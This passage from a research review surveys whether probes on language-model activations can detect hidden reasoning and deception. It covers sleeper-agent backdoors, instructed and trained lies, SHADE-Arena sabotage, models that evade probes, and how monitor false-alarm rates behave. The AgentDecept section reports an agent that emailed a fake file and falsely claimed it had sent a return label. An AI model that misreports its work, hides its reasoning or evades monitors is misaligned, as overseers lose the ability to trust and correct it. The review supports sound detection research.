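In an ICML 2026 workshop abstract, Singh and colleagues reported scores from +1.79 to +2.38 for Qwen3-4B Instruct on GSM8K (school maths) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts). They called this their cleanest detection of hidden reasoning, but they don't mention any adjustment for text length in the abstract.

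The full paper, from August, shows why the score needed an adjustment for response length. Without it, the reasoning-trained version of the model, Qwen3-4B Thinking, scored +2.37 on GSM8K and +1.90 on factual questions such as how many states the US has, which shouldn't need hidden reasoning. Singh and colleagues then removed the part of each feature that varied with the logarithm of the response length, much as Gjølbye and colleagues had done with directness. The GSM8K score fell to +1.87 and the factual score to +0.13. Before the adjustment, five of eight tests on trivial questions gave scores significantly above zero, and none of those five remained significant afterward. Another test became marginally significant, but not after a correction for the number of tests. The adjustment also eliminated the Instruct model's result on StrategyQA, which was half of what Singh and colleagues had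 described in their abstract as the cleanest detection.

The adjusted score is much less affected by length, but it still doesn't detect hidden reasoning. On StrategyQA, the Instruct model's neutral responses had a median length of 254 tokens, compared with 372 for step-by-step responses and 6 for answer-only ones. A model that writes 254 tokens in reply to a yes-or-no question is probably explaining its answer in the text, more or less step by step, so its behaviour should resemble step-by-step reasoning. Singh and colleagues say that the score measures this resemblance, not a hidden process.

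These lengths also make the adjustment unreliable. The answer-only responses on StrategyQA all had about six tokens, while nearly all the neutral ones had over 100. Because the lengths don't overlap, the adjustment has to extrapolate how an answer-only response of 200 tokens would behave, with no data to check the result against.

Very short responses could produce a positive score just because their measurements are noisy. A trend in uncertainty fitted to six tokens will vary far more from question to question than one fitted to hundreds. Suppose the trend was always 0 in neutral and step-by-step responses, and +1 or −1 with equal frequency in answer-only ones. All three would average 0, but the two distances would be 1 and 0, so the score on this feature would be +1. Adjusting for length shifts the averages but doesn't remove this scatter. In Singh and colleagues' data, the averages under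 the three prompts are usually close together even where the score is clearly positive. The uncertainty trend also contributed most to the Thinking model's score on GSM8K. Both findings fit this explanation, but they don't prove it.

Only the last of the six features uses the model's activations, and it adds very little. On one of the two computing set-ups, it was non-zero in 70 of 1,200 cases (33 positive, 37 negative). The workshop abstract concluded from suppression tests that the Thinking model spreads its reasoning over many steps, but the full paper makes no claim about which steps matter.

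Singh and colleagues raise another problem, which applies equally to Gjølbye and colleagues' correction. If hidden reasoning causes a model to write more, removing everything that varies with length also removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. To separate the effect of length from that of hidden reasoning, researchers have to control length directly. The filler experiments did this by using the same filler for every question in a given test.

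### Controls for a credible study

These failures suggest several checks for anyone who claims to have found reasoning in a model's geometry.

- Compare the geometry with simple facts about the text. When Sun and colleagues predicted correctness from the number of steps alone, the AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.85 for their geometric features. It stayed at 0.85 when they balanced the lengths of right and wrong solutions. A classifier that reads the whole text would be a harder rival.
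- Report results before and after correcting for length, try more than one correction, and check that the groups overlap in length.
- Vary the reasoning and the format independently, as Zhou and colleagues did with logic, topic and language.
- Include questions too easy to need hidden reasoning. The unadjusted detection score failed this test.
- Train the probe on random labels as well, and compare any change to the activations with random changes of the same size.
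- Keep all responses to one question on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Masoomi and colleagues did. Otherwise a classifier can do well by recognising the question.
- Fix the detector's threshold before testing it on unfamiliar material. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, chose each threshold on validation data and left it alone when they moved to new tasks. They also multiplied the share of positive cases that a detector caught by the share of negative cases that it correctly passed, so a detector that flags everything scores zero.

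To support a claim about hidden reasoning, a study also needs to compare cases with the same visible text but different hidden computation, a control that Manson's study lacked. Brauer and colleagues came close to this when they swapped stored values between runs with identical dots, so neither the number of dots nor their format could explain why the model's answer shifted.

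## Linear probes that read undisclosed answers and deception

A reasoning model can keep writing as if it were undecided after its answer has become easy to predict from its activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

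They cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried three ways of predicting the answer the model would eventually give:

- a probe that reads the activations up to the cut;
- forced answering, which ends the reasoning at the cut and makes the model pick an option at once;
- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text up to the cut and names an option, or replies "N/A" if the model hasn't shown a preference.

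On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe assigned over 90% probability to the model's final answer from the start.

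Boppana and colleagues measure the gap between the probe and the monitor by comparing how fast each one's accuracy rises over a response. If the probe went from 80% to 90% and the monitor from 20% to 90%, the rises would be 0.1 and 0.7, and the difference 0.6. On MMLU-Redux, the difference was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.435 for GPT-OSS. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 but only to 0.227 for GPT-OSS. A value near zero means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as in the activations. The probe can still lead by a constant amount, and it did stay somewhat ahead on the harder questions.

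The extra text on easy questions seems to contribute little. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. But some of the visible hesitation was real, since the model backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout as in other responses.

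These results don't show that an observer needs activations to learn the answer. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the questions itself, so the gap measures what the text discloses. An observer who knew the subject could often have guessed the model's answer to an easy question. Forced answering, which reads no activations, also recovered the answer about as early as the probe did. It shows that the model can already use the information at that point, which the probe alone can't establish.

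A standard linear probe, which reads one token's activation at a time, identified DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer 32% of the time, barely above the 28% for a probe trained on random labels. An attention probe scored 88% because it learned which tokens to read. It assigns each token a learned weight, averages the activations using those weights, and then separates the answers with a linear boundary.

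### Catching planted sleeper agents

Deception is harder to label than a multiple-choice answer because there is no final option to check a probe against. Anthropic researchers avoided this problem in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) by using the company's sleeper agents, models whose triggers and misbehaviour they already knew. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. It behaved normally on other questions in both years.

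Their detector needed only two short texts.

1. In both texts, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The reply is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. The researchers record the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer.
3. They subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, which gives a direction.
4. For a new prompt, they record the activation at its last token, before the model has written anything, and take its dot product with that direction. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

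Suppose activations had two entries, with (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction from "yes" to "no" would be (2, −1). A prompt with the activation (4, 1) would score 8 − 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) would score 2 − 3 = −1.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentions code or a year. It separated nothing on the original model, which lacked the sleeper-agent training. It also barely responded to the year on non-coding questions, so it wasn't simply detecting "2024".

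The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked and looked for the reason. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would trigger misbehaviour and those that wouldn't was the largest source of variation among the activations. A difference that large can be detected along many directions. Probes built from pairs of true and false answers to unrelated factual questions reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers therefore warn that the signal might be a by-product of inserting the backdoor, in which case it would be absent from a model that became deceptive by itself.

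### From planted triggers to lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (ICML, a machine learning conference, 2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect deception without relying on a backdoor. They trained it on pairs of texts that stated the same fact, one after an instruction to be honest and the other after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe scored each token of a response, and they averaged the scores. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

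Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens pooled across all the chat responses, instead of the average score for each response. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

Most alarms from a detector like this would still be false if deception were rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch about 73 of those and flag about 999 honest responses, so only one alarm in 15 would be real.

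Cooney and colleagues then compared lies a model tells on instruction with lies it learned in training. For the instructed lies, they used trivia questions and 64 prompts that induced lying. For the trained lies, they made 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One version treated every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The models stated these secrets in their chains of thought, which was evidence that the models still held the beliefs they were denying.

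Goldowsky-Dill's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.52 on trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but few lies reached the threshold for being flagged. If the probe still flagged 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the trained lies.

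Another probe held up better, though its balanced accuracy still fell from 0.81 to 0.65. After each answer, the model is asked "did you lie?", and the probe reads the activation at the yes or no that follows. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only responses whose chain of thought revealed the belief.

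Encouragingly, all the detectors worked better on instructed lies in more capable models, across a set of 31 open models. Cooney and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds for trained lies.

### Truth or obedience?

If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. The question formats in the previous section raise the same problem. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected false answers from models playing these characters and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants.

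In that form, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt and tested the probes again. In a separate test, they told the model to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

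| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one yes/no pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cooney, "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe built from a yes/no pair, which had detected the sleeper agents, was nearly useless here even in the easiest test. That fits Anthropic's warning, although the task was also different, since the model was playing a character rather than waiting for a trigger. The other two older probes did well only when the two kinds of answer followed different prompts.

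The new probe is also linear and was trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. It differs in that some of its training examples include an instruction to answer incorrectly, so only the false answers in those examples follow the instruction. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove that confound. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the training data contained none of these characters. But the team reports no false-positive rates and expects further confounds. In Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all their confound tests but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a character prompt.

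It is also debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. The researchers count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. If lying is defined by the character's beliefs instead, some of the failed probes could arguably have given the right answer.

A single direction may not cover every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their probes worked. One universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. To get the larger gain, a developer would have to know in advance which type to expect.

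### Agents that misreport their work

In all these tests, researchers had told or trained the models to say false things. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for deception that nobody had requested. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and added pressure, such as a corrupted file or a message from a supposed authority. One agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It created a text file with the original file's name, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's report with a record of the agent's actions and judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's.

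Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect explicit false claims and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained such claims. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of honest turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at a 2% false positive rate and all of them at 5%.

A few high-scoring honest cases are enough to produce this combination. For example, a probe might score 98 of 100 honest runs below all 100 deceptive runs, but score the other two above 80 of the deceptive runs. The AUROC is (98 × 100 + 2 × 20) / 10,000 = 0.984. A threshold that allows only one false alarm detects just 20 deceptive runs, because it has to be higher than the score of one of those two honest runs. A threshold that allows two false alarms detects all 100. For a monitor that has to check a lot of honest behaviour, the detection rate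 at a low false-positive rate matters more than the AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues also couldn't probe the agent that made the false claims, because Gemini's weights are private. They instead fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash picked up from the transcripts, and the evidence of each false claim was in their record of the agent's actions. The probe might work as a text monitor that takes little compute, but the experiment can't show that it detects anything the agent kept out of its text.

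*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides stronger evidence because its probes read the agents themselves. The researchers used SHADE-Arena, where agents pursue a harmful side goal during ordinary work, and counted how many of an agent's steps each detector flagged after sabotage began. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of these steps than a separate language model, Kimi K3, acting as a monitor. It also did better than asking the agent to monitor itself or report what it had done. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the probe's lead over Kimi K3 was 25 to 28 percentage points. Probes did much worse on the smallest models, and on three larger ones they were still improving at 153,000 training examples. Of the deception results covered here, these best support the case that a probe can add to output-level monitoring at a usable false-positive rate.

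### Does a curved boundary work better?

If honest activations formed a cluster and deceptive ones formed a ring around it, no flat boundary could separate them, but a curved one could. Manson argues that linear probes are likely to fall short in ways like this because they give a binary signal while deception comes in degrees, because deception may change several properties of the activations at once, and because they must be trained on known examples of deception.

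The first objection is mistaken because a linear probe gives a continuous score, which becomes binary only when somebody sets a threshold. The second can be tested by training flat and curved boundaries on the same activations. The third is too strong, since Anthropic's probe used no examples of the behaviour it detected.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then trained linear probes and small neural networks to tell the copies' activations apart. In four models, a linear probe had an AUROC of 1.000 by the third layer, and in the fifth it reached 0.9997, so a curved boundary can't do measurably better.

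Zolfaghari also ran six geometric analyses. One measured the distance between the two groups relative to their spread, and another measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations fill. The shapes varied greatly between model families. The effective rank fell to about 1.06 in an early layer of Llama and Qwen but never below 60 in the two Gemma models. A flat boundary separated the two groups perfectly in both cases, so knowing the overall shape would not have improved detection.

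But it isn't clear that these probes detected dishonesty. Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random subsets of the data, so the two didn't differ in honesty, and a probe still distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Evidently, fine-tuning itself leaves differences that a probe can detect. The direction that separated these copies was different from the one that separated correct from incorrect training, but the main probe's score was so close to perfect that it's hard to tell how much these differences contributed to it.

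When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. This is puzzling, because the same approach had transferred almost perfectly to a different exam in four of the models. If the probe depended only on wording, it should have failed on that exam too. The study also didn't test strategic deception. The second copy had simply learned wrong answers, and there is no evidence that it still represented the right ones.

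Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a more useful comparison, because their task left room for improvement. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive chat and tested them on four other kinds of lie:

- false claims about what the model is, such as being human;
- denying that it knows a user's gender;
- choosing wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects;
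- denying that it knows how to do something dangerous.

In Mistral-Small-24B, a flat boundary averaged an AUROC of 0.47. A quadratic boundary, which can curve, averaged 0.42, and a method that first reduces the activations to a plane averaged 0.48. In Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic boundary averaged 0.54, slightly better than the flat boundary's 0.49. All these averages are close to chance, so the differences are little evidence of which shape is best.

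The probes failed even though a readable signal was present. When Moustafa and colleagues asked each model whether its last response was deceptive and trained a new linear probe on each kind of lie separately, the average AUROC was 0.93 in Mistral and 0.77 in Gemma. For the last kind of lie, the original linear probe scored only 0.13 to 0.14 in Mistral, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A curved boundary won't fix a probe whose learned direction reverses on new material.

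Flexible boundaries also need more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which concerns social bias rather than deception, tested artificial data on curved surfaces, where curved boundaries should in theory help. Once the data contained realistic noise, curved boundaries did no better than flat ones, and even a method given the exact surface gained almost nothing. In tests with calibrated thresholds, linear probes made 69 of 72 possible detections, compared with 53 for neural networks and 46 for another type of curved boundary.

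More flexible detectors sometimes beat linear probes. In one comparison in *Telling FIBS*, an ensemble of small neural networks scored 0.94 and an ensemble of linear probes 0.89, though a probe of the paper's own design scored 0.98. The extra flexibility may have helped because the training set was much larger. Damirchi and colleagues' network, which reads the changes between layers, also beat a linear probe at recognising correct answers. But so far, choosing better training examples (von Klinski and colleagues) and reading the right tokens (Boppana and colleagues) have brought larger improvements. No head-to-head test covered here shows that the curvature of a path or the number of dimensions detects deception better than a well-trained linear probe.

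### Models that resist a probe

A probe may still be able to read information that a model hides from readers of its text. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, found that models trained to leak secrets through ordinary-looking text still left traces that linear probes could read. But a model trained against a probe can sometimes learn to evade it, which is why *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) counts the deceptive responses that its detector misses. A model that has come to believe its own justification isn't lying by Cooney and colleagues' definition, so a probe for lies may have no lie to detect.

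## Must hidden reasoning leave a geometric trace? The general arguments

A model that learns to evade one probe may still do the same reasoning in a form that another probe could read. Experiments can't show whether such a probe always exists, or whether anyone could find it, because they test only particular models and detectors. The general arguments start from how information has to travel through a network.

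### Why some decoder exists

Suppose a model silently adds two atomic numbers. If it recalls 74 for tungsten and adds 6 for carbon, it answers 80. If it wrongly recalls 26 for tungsten, it answers 32. The later layers can't produce different answers from identical activations, so the activations must differ between the two cases. A decoder must therefore exist, which is a rule that takes the activations and returns the intermediate result. In the worst case, the rule is an enormous table that matches activations to results.

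*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation in a standard transformer. The weights that would give two prompts the same activation are as rare as points on a line drawn across a sheet of paper. Random starting weights have no chance of being among them, and ordinary training doesn't move the weights there. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations by working from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation.

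The activations therefore contain everything needed to repeat whatever the model worked out from the text. But a decoder for a piece of reasoning could exist even if the model never did that reasoning, because the decoder could recover the prompt and do the reasoning itself.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Such maps were then fitted to language models with random weights, on a task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. The maps passed every intervention test, although an untrained model can't do the task. A decoder's success is therefore evidence about a model only if the decoder is too simple to do the task itself.

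### Why a simple decoder might work

Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps they needed became simpler as training progressed, which suggests that training arranges information in a more regular way. There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks and found that networks computing the same function can have very different representations. But the representations can vary much less if the network must keep working when noise disturbs its weights, and they must then represent what the task requires.

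A model might avoid this regularity by encrypting its intermediate results. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data. For example, a computer can add encrypted versions of 2 and 3 without decrypting either, and the result decrypts to 5. So a system can reason in steps without any step being readable. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason networks tend to learn simpler formats.

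The argument that hiding reasoning would hurt a model's performance is strong for complete encryption but much weaker for evading one particular detector, because models trained to make their internal representations follow straighter paths from token to token predicted text as well as before.

### A decoder that nobody can find

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) is a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. It studies how hard detection is by modeling it as a game with four steps.

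1. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no to every input.
2. A random draw picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered version that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. A defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered version with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function in full and has to tell which case it is.

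A defender with unlimited computing power can tell triggers from ordinary inputs if triggers are rare enough. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from samples of the old one's behaviour, then runs the new functions on the suspicious input. If most of their outputs differ from that of the function under inspection, the defender flags the input as a trigger. The chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε, the probability that a random input is a trigger, times the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the product is 0.001. A large language model's VC dimension is probably in the billions at least, so triggers would have to be far rarer for this guarantee to be useful.

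Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defender with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit of reasonable size. The attacker runs both the original circuit and the altered one through an obfuscator, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two with the same behaviour. The altered circuit contains the trigger, and the defender can inspect the whole circuit, but finding the trigger would take too long.

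The best reply comes from the paper itself, which suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the training process. In the proof, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger.

Some kinds of function are also easy to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. If the altered tree is wrong on very few inputs, the trigger must follow an unusually long series of tests. Only about one random input in a million follows any particular series of 20, so the defender only needs to count the tests applied to the input. This works because the defender looks at how the tree reached its answer, which is similar to what a geometric detector is meant to do with a network.

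*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how a trainer can plant a backdoor in a deeper network. The backdoor is a secret pattern that barely changes the output when added to any input. Other people can't efficiently find such pairs of original and altered inputs. The weights look almost exactly like those of a network without the backdoor, so even unlimited computing power does little to help tell the two apart. Earlier constructions either covered only one hidden layer or depended on obfuscation too slow for practical use.

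The result applies only to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. It also concerns someone who inspects a network without knowing the secret pattern, whereas a monitor sees each input as the model processes it. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographic functions usually require careful design and that small changes can destroy their security. It would be surprising if training produced such a function by accident, though their result shows that a fairly natural network component can have cryptographic properties.

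These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every network, but we can conclude much less from them about the networks that training produces.

A detector could also fail because there is no common pattern to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a model that looks up its answers in a huge table. Some answers might be deceptive, but their location in the table wouldn't distinguish them from the rest. A less extreme example is a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, even though no component of the program represents that attack. Interrogators can sometimes detect lies because many people feel stress when they lie. A probe also needs a feature that different deceptions share, and whether models have one is an empirical question.

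### The same function in a different shape

The activation vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Suppose a network multiplies the first entry of each by three, and the next layer divides that entry by three before using it. The vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. The network still computes the same function, but a monitor that measured angles would report that two unrelated activations had become similar.

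Normalisation largely prevents this in the residual stream. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries before a layer uses it. RMSNorm rescales both (1, 0) and its stretched version, (3, 0), to (1.41, 0), so if the next layer divides by three to undo the stretch, it gets (0.47, 0) instead of (1.41, 0). The stretch doesn't affect (0, 1). The next layer can't undo the stretch with one fixed set of weights, because the correction depends on the vector.

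*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that RMSNorm allows rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. It also shows how to rewrite the older LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving some of its work into neighbouring layers. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) finds that even fewer changes are allowed when a model keeps the learned multipliers that follow normalisation as separate weights. An RMSNorm model can then generally only reorder the entries and flip their signs, while a LayerNorm model can reorder them and flip all the signs together. In seven models, these changes altered the output scores by at most about 0.0001, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by more than 100.

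Angles in the residual stream are therefore fairly safe from this kind of rewriting. Lengths are less safe, because normalisation cancels any factor that multiplies the whole stream. Making a model's residual stream ten times as large throughout could leave its behaviour unchanged, but it would change a score that depends on a path's scale, such as Manson's surface area.

The vectors inside an attention head can be changed much more freely. Theus and colleagues note that they can undergo any invertible transformation if the matching weights undo it. For example, tripling one entry in every query and dividing the same entry in every key by three would leave every query–key product the same but change the angles between keys. Comparing stored keys directly therefore requires more caution than comparing residual-stream activations.

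Unused information can also distort the geometry. Suppose two inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we add a third entry that is always 3 and that no later layer reads. The activations become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9 without any change in the output. Normalisation wouldn't prevent this, because the extra entry shrinks the original entries of both vectors by the same factor, and later weights can scale them back up.

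In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the geometry of a network with one hidden layer can change while its function stays the same. Such a network can add unused features, duplicate existing ones or, with some activation functions, rescale them. With enough hidden units and a small enough set of test inputs, it can compute the same function with almost any pattern of similarities between activations.

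Theiss and colleagues also give the main reply. If training selects the version of the network with the smallest weights, then under certain conditions only one pattern of similarities is possible. Unused features disappear, and the others count in proportion to their contribution to the output. Developers often penalise large weights during training, so real models may come closer to this than to the extreme cases, but nobody has proved it for a transformer.

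Even without such tricks, the similarity of two networks' activations can be a poor guide to whether they perform the same computation. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise one easy feature and one hard feature. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for over half the variation in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. Its activations looked very similar to those of a network trained on the easy feature alone. If a hidden plan also accounts for little of the variation, measures of overall shape could easily miss it.

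A probe trained on the hard feature could still find it, because the network uses a flat boundary to read it from that layer. So this is a stronger objection to searching for unusual shapes than to looking for something specific. Measuring similarity in the form that the next component uses also helps, as *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) recommends. For example, Haiku's character counts and line widths line up closely only after a boundary head transforms them.

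*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that models with very similar representations almost always behaved similarly on the task. Models often behaved similarly without having similar representations, though, so a new model could behave like a known deceptive one even if their representations are very different.

### Hard work and bad intentions

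Many geometric measures respond to how demanding a task is. They include the dimension count that Masoomi and colleagues used, the curvature in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, and the directness that Gjølbye and colleagues measured, which still does so after correcting for length. None of the tasks in these studies involved deception. A monitor that flagged complicated paths would flag honest reasoning about hard math problems and miss lies that take little computation.

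Such a monitor could be more useful if it compared the model's effort with what the visible task requires. Complicated internal activity during a simple task, such as telling the time, would be worth investigating. The comparison would help little on difficult tasks, where a model could do some extra reasoning without standing out. It would also require a good estimate of how much effort an honest answer takes.

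Detectors aimed at deception itself can have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on human-like misalignment needs stronger evidence, tested Goldowsky-Dill's probes on harmless falsehoods. Some prompts asked the model for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", and others asked it to recite or translate someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged deception even though the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

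Smith and colleagues explain why intent is hard to label, using the example of a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. The summaries alone can't show whether it was planning to get around the monitor or had simply acquired a habit of writing that way.

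Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the other party seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A poker player who bluffs will stop if the opponent has clearly seen the cards, but an animal that plays dead by instinct may carry on. With enough cases that pass such tests, researchers could check whether a geometric signal follows intent or only effort. Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't yet have enough examples of strategic deception to do this, so a detector might already work without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

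### One concealed response in ten thousand

Even with a detector that responds only to concealment, apart from occasional mistakes, false alarms become a bigger problem as concealment gets rarer. Suppose a model writes a million responses and conceals something in one out of every 10,000. That gives 100 concealed responses and 999,900 honest ones. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 95 of the concealed responses. If it flags 1% of honest responses, it also raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are correct is

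95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

A second check on the flagged responses can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that the second check also catches 95% of the concealed responses it sees.

| Stage | Concealed responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Second check, with independent mistakes | 90 | 100 | 47% |
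| Second check that repeats half the false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 1,700 hours to review the alarms from the first check alone. Adding an independent second check reduces that to about 32 hours.

Two probes that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes, though a more specific probe can sometimes correct a general one. Natarajan and colleagues had a model play a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company's reputation. When the model answered truthfully, their baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on outright lies did not. Checking the model's actions, or the facts it reports, would probably give more independent evidence than a second probe.

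The hypothetical detector is also better than many real ones. In one *Telling FIBS* test, models followed a hint and then hid that they had used it. On most of the larger models, one probe caught 53–97% of these lies and flagged 0–7% of honest answers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a million responses would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Even if the detector caught 95% of real cases, only about one alarm in 530 would be correct.

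A detector can still be useful when concealment is rare. A response flagged by the invented detector is 94 times more likely to involve concealment than one picked at random. A developer who wants to know whether a model ever conceals its reasoning may need only one confirmed case. The developer can also limit monitoring to situations where the model would have something to gain from concealment. If one response in 100 involved concealment in those situations, 49% of the same detector's alarms would be correct without a second check.

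Counting alarms is a poor substitute for reviewing them. Without any concealment, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 alarms per million responses, with a standard deviation of about 100. The 100 concealed responses raise the expected total by only 94, so the total could easily look normal. Extra checks also discard some real cases. Two independent checks would miss about ten of the 100 concealed responses, and could miss many more if the model has learned to evade the detector.
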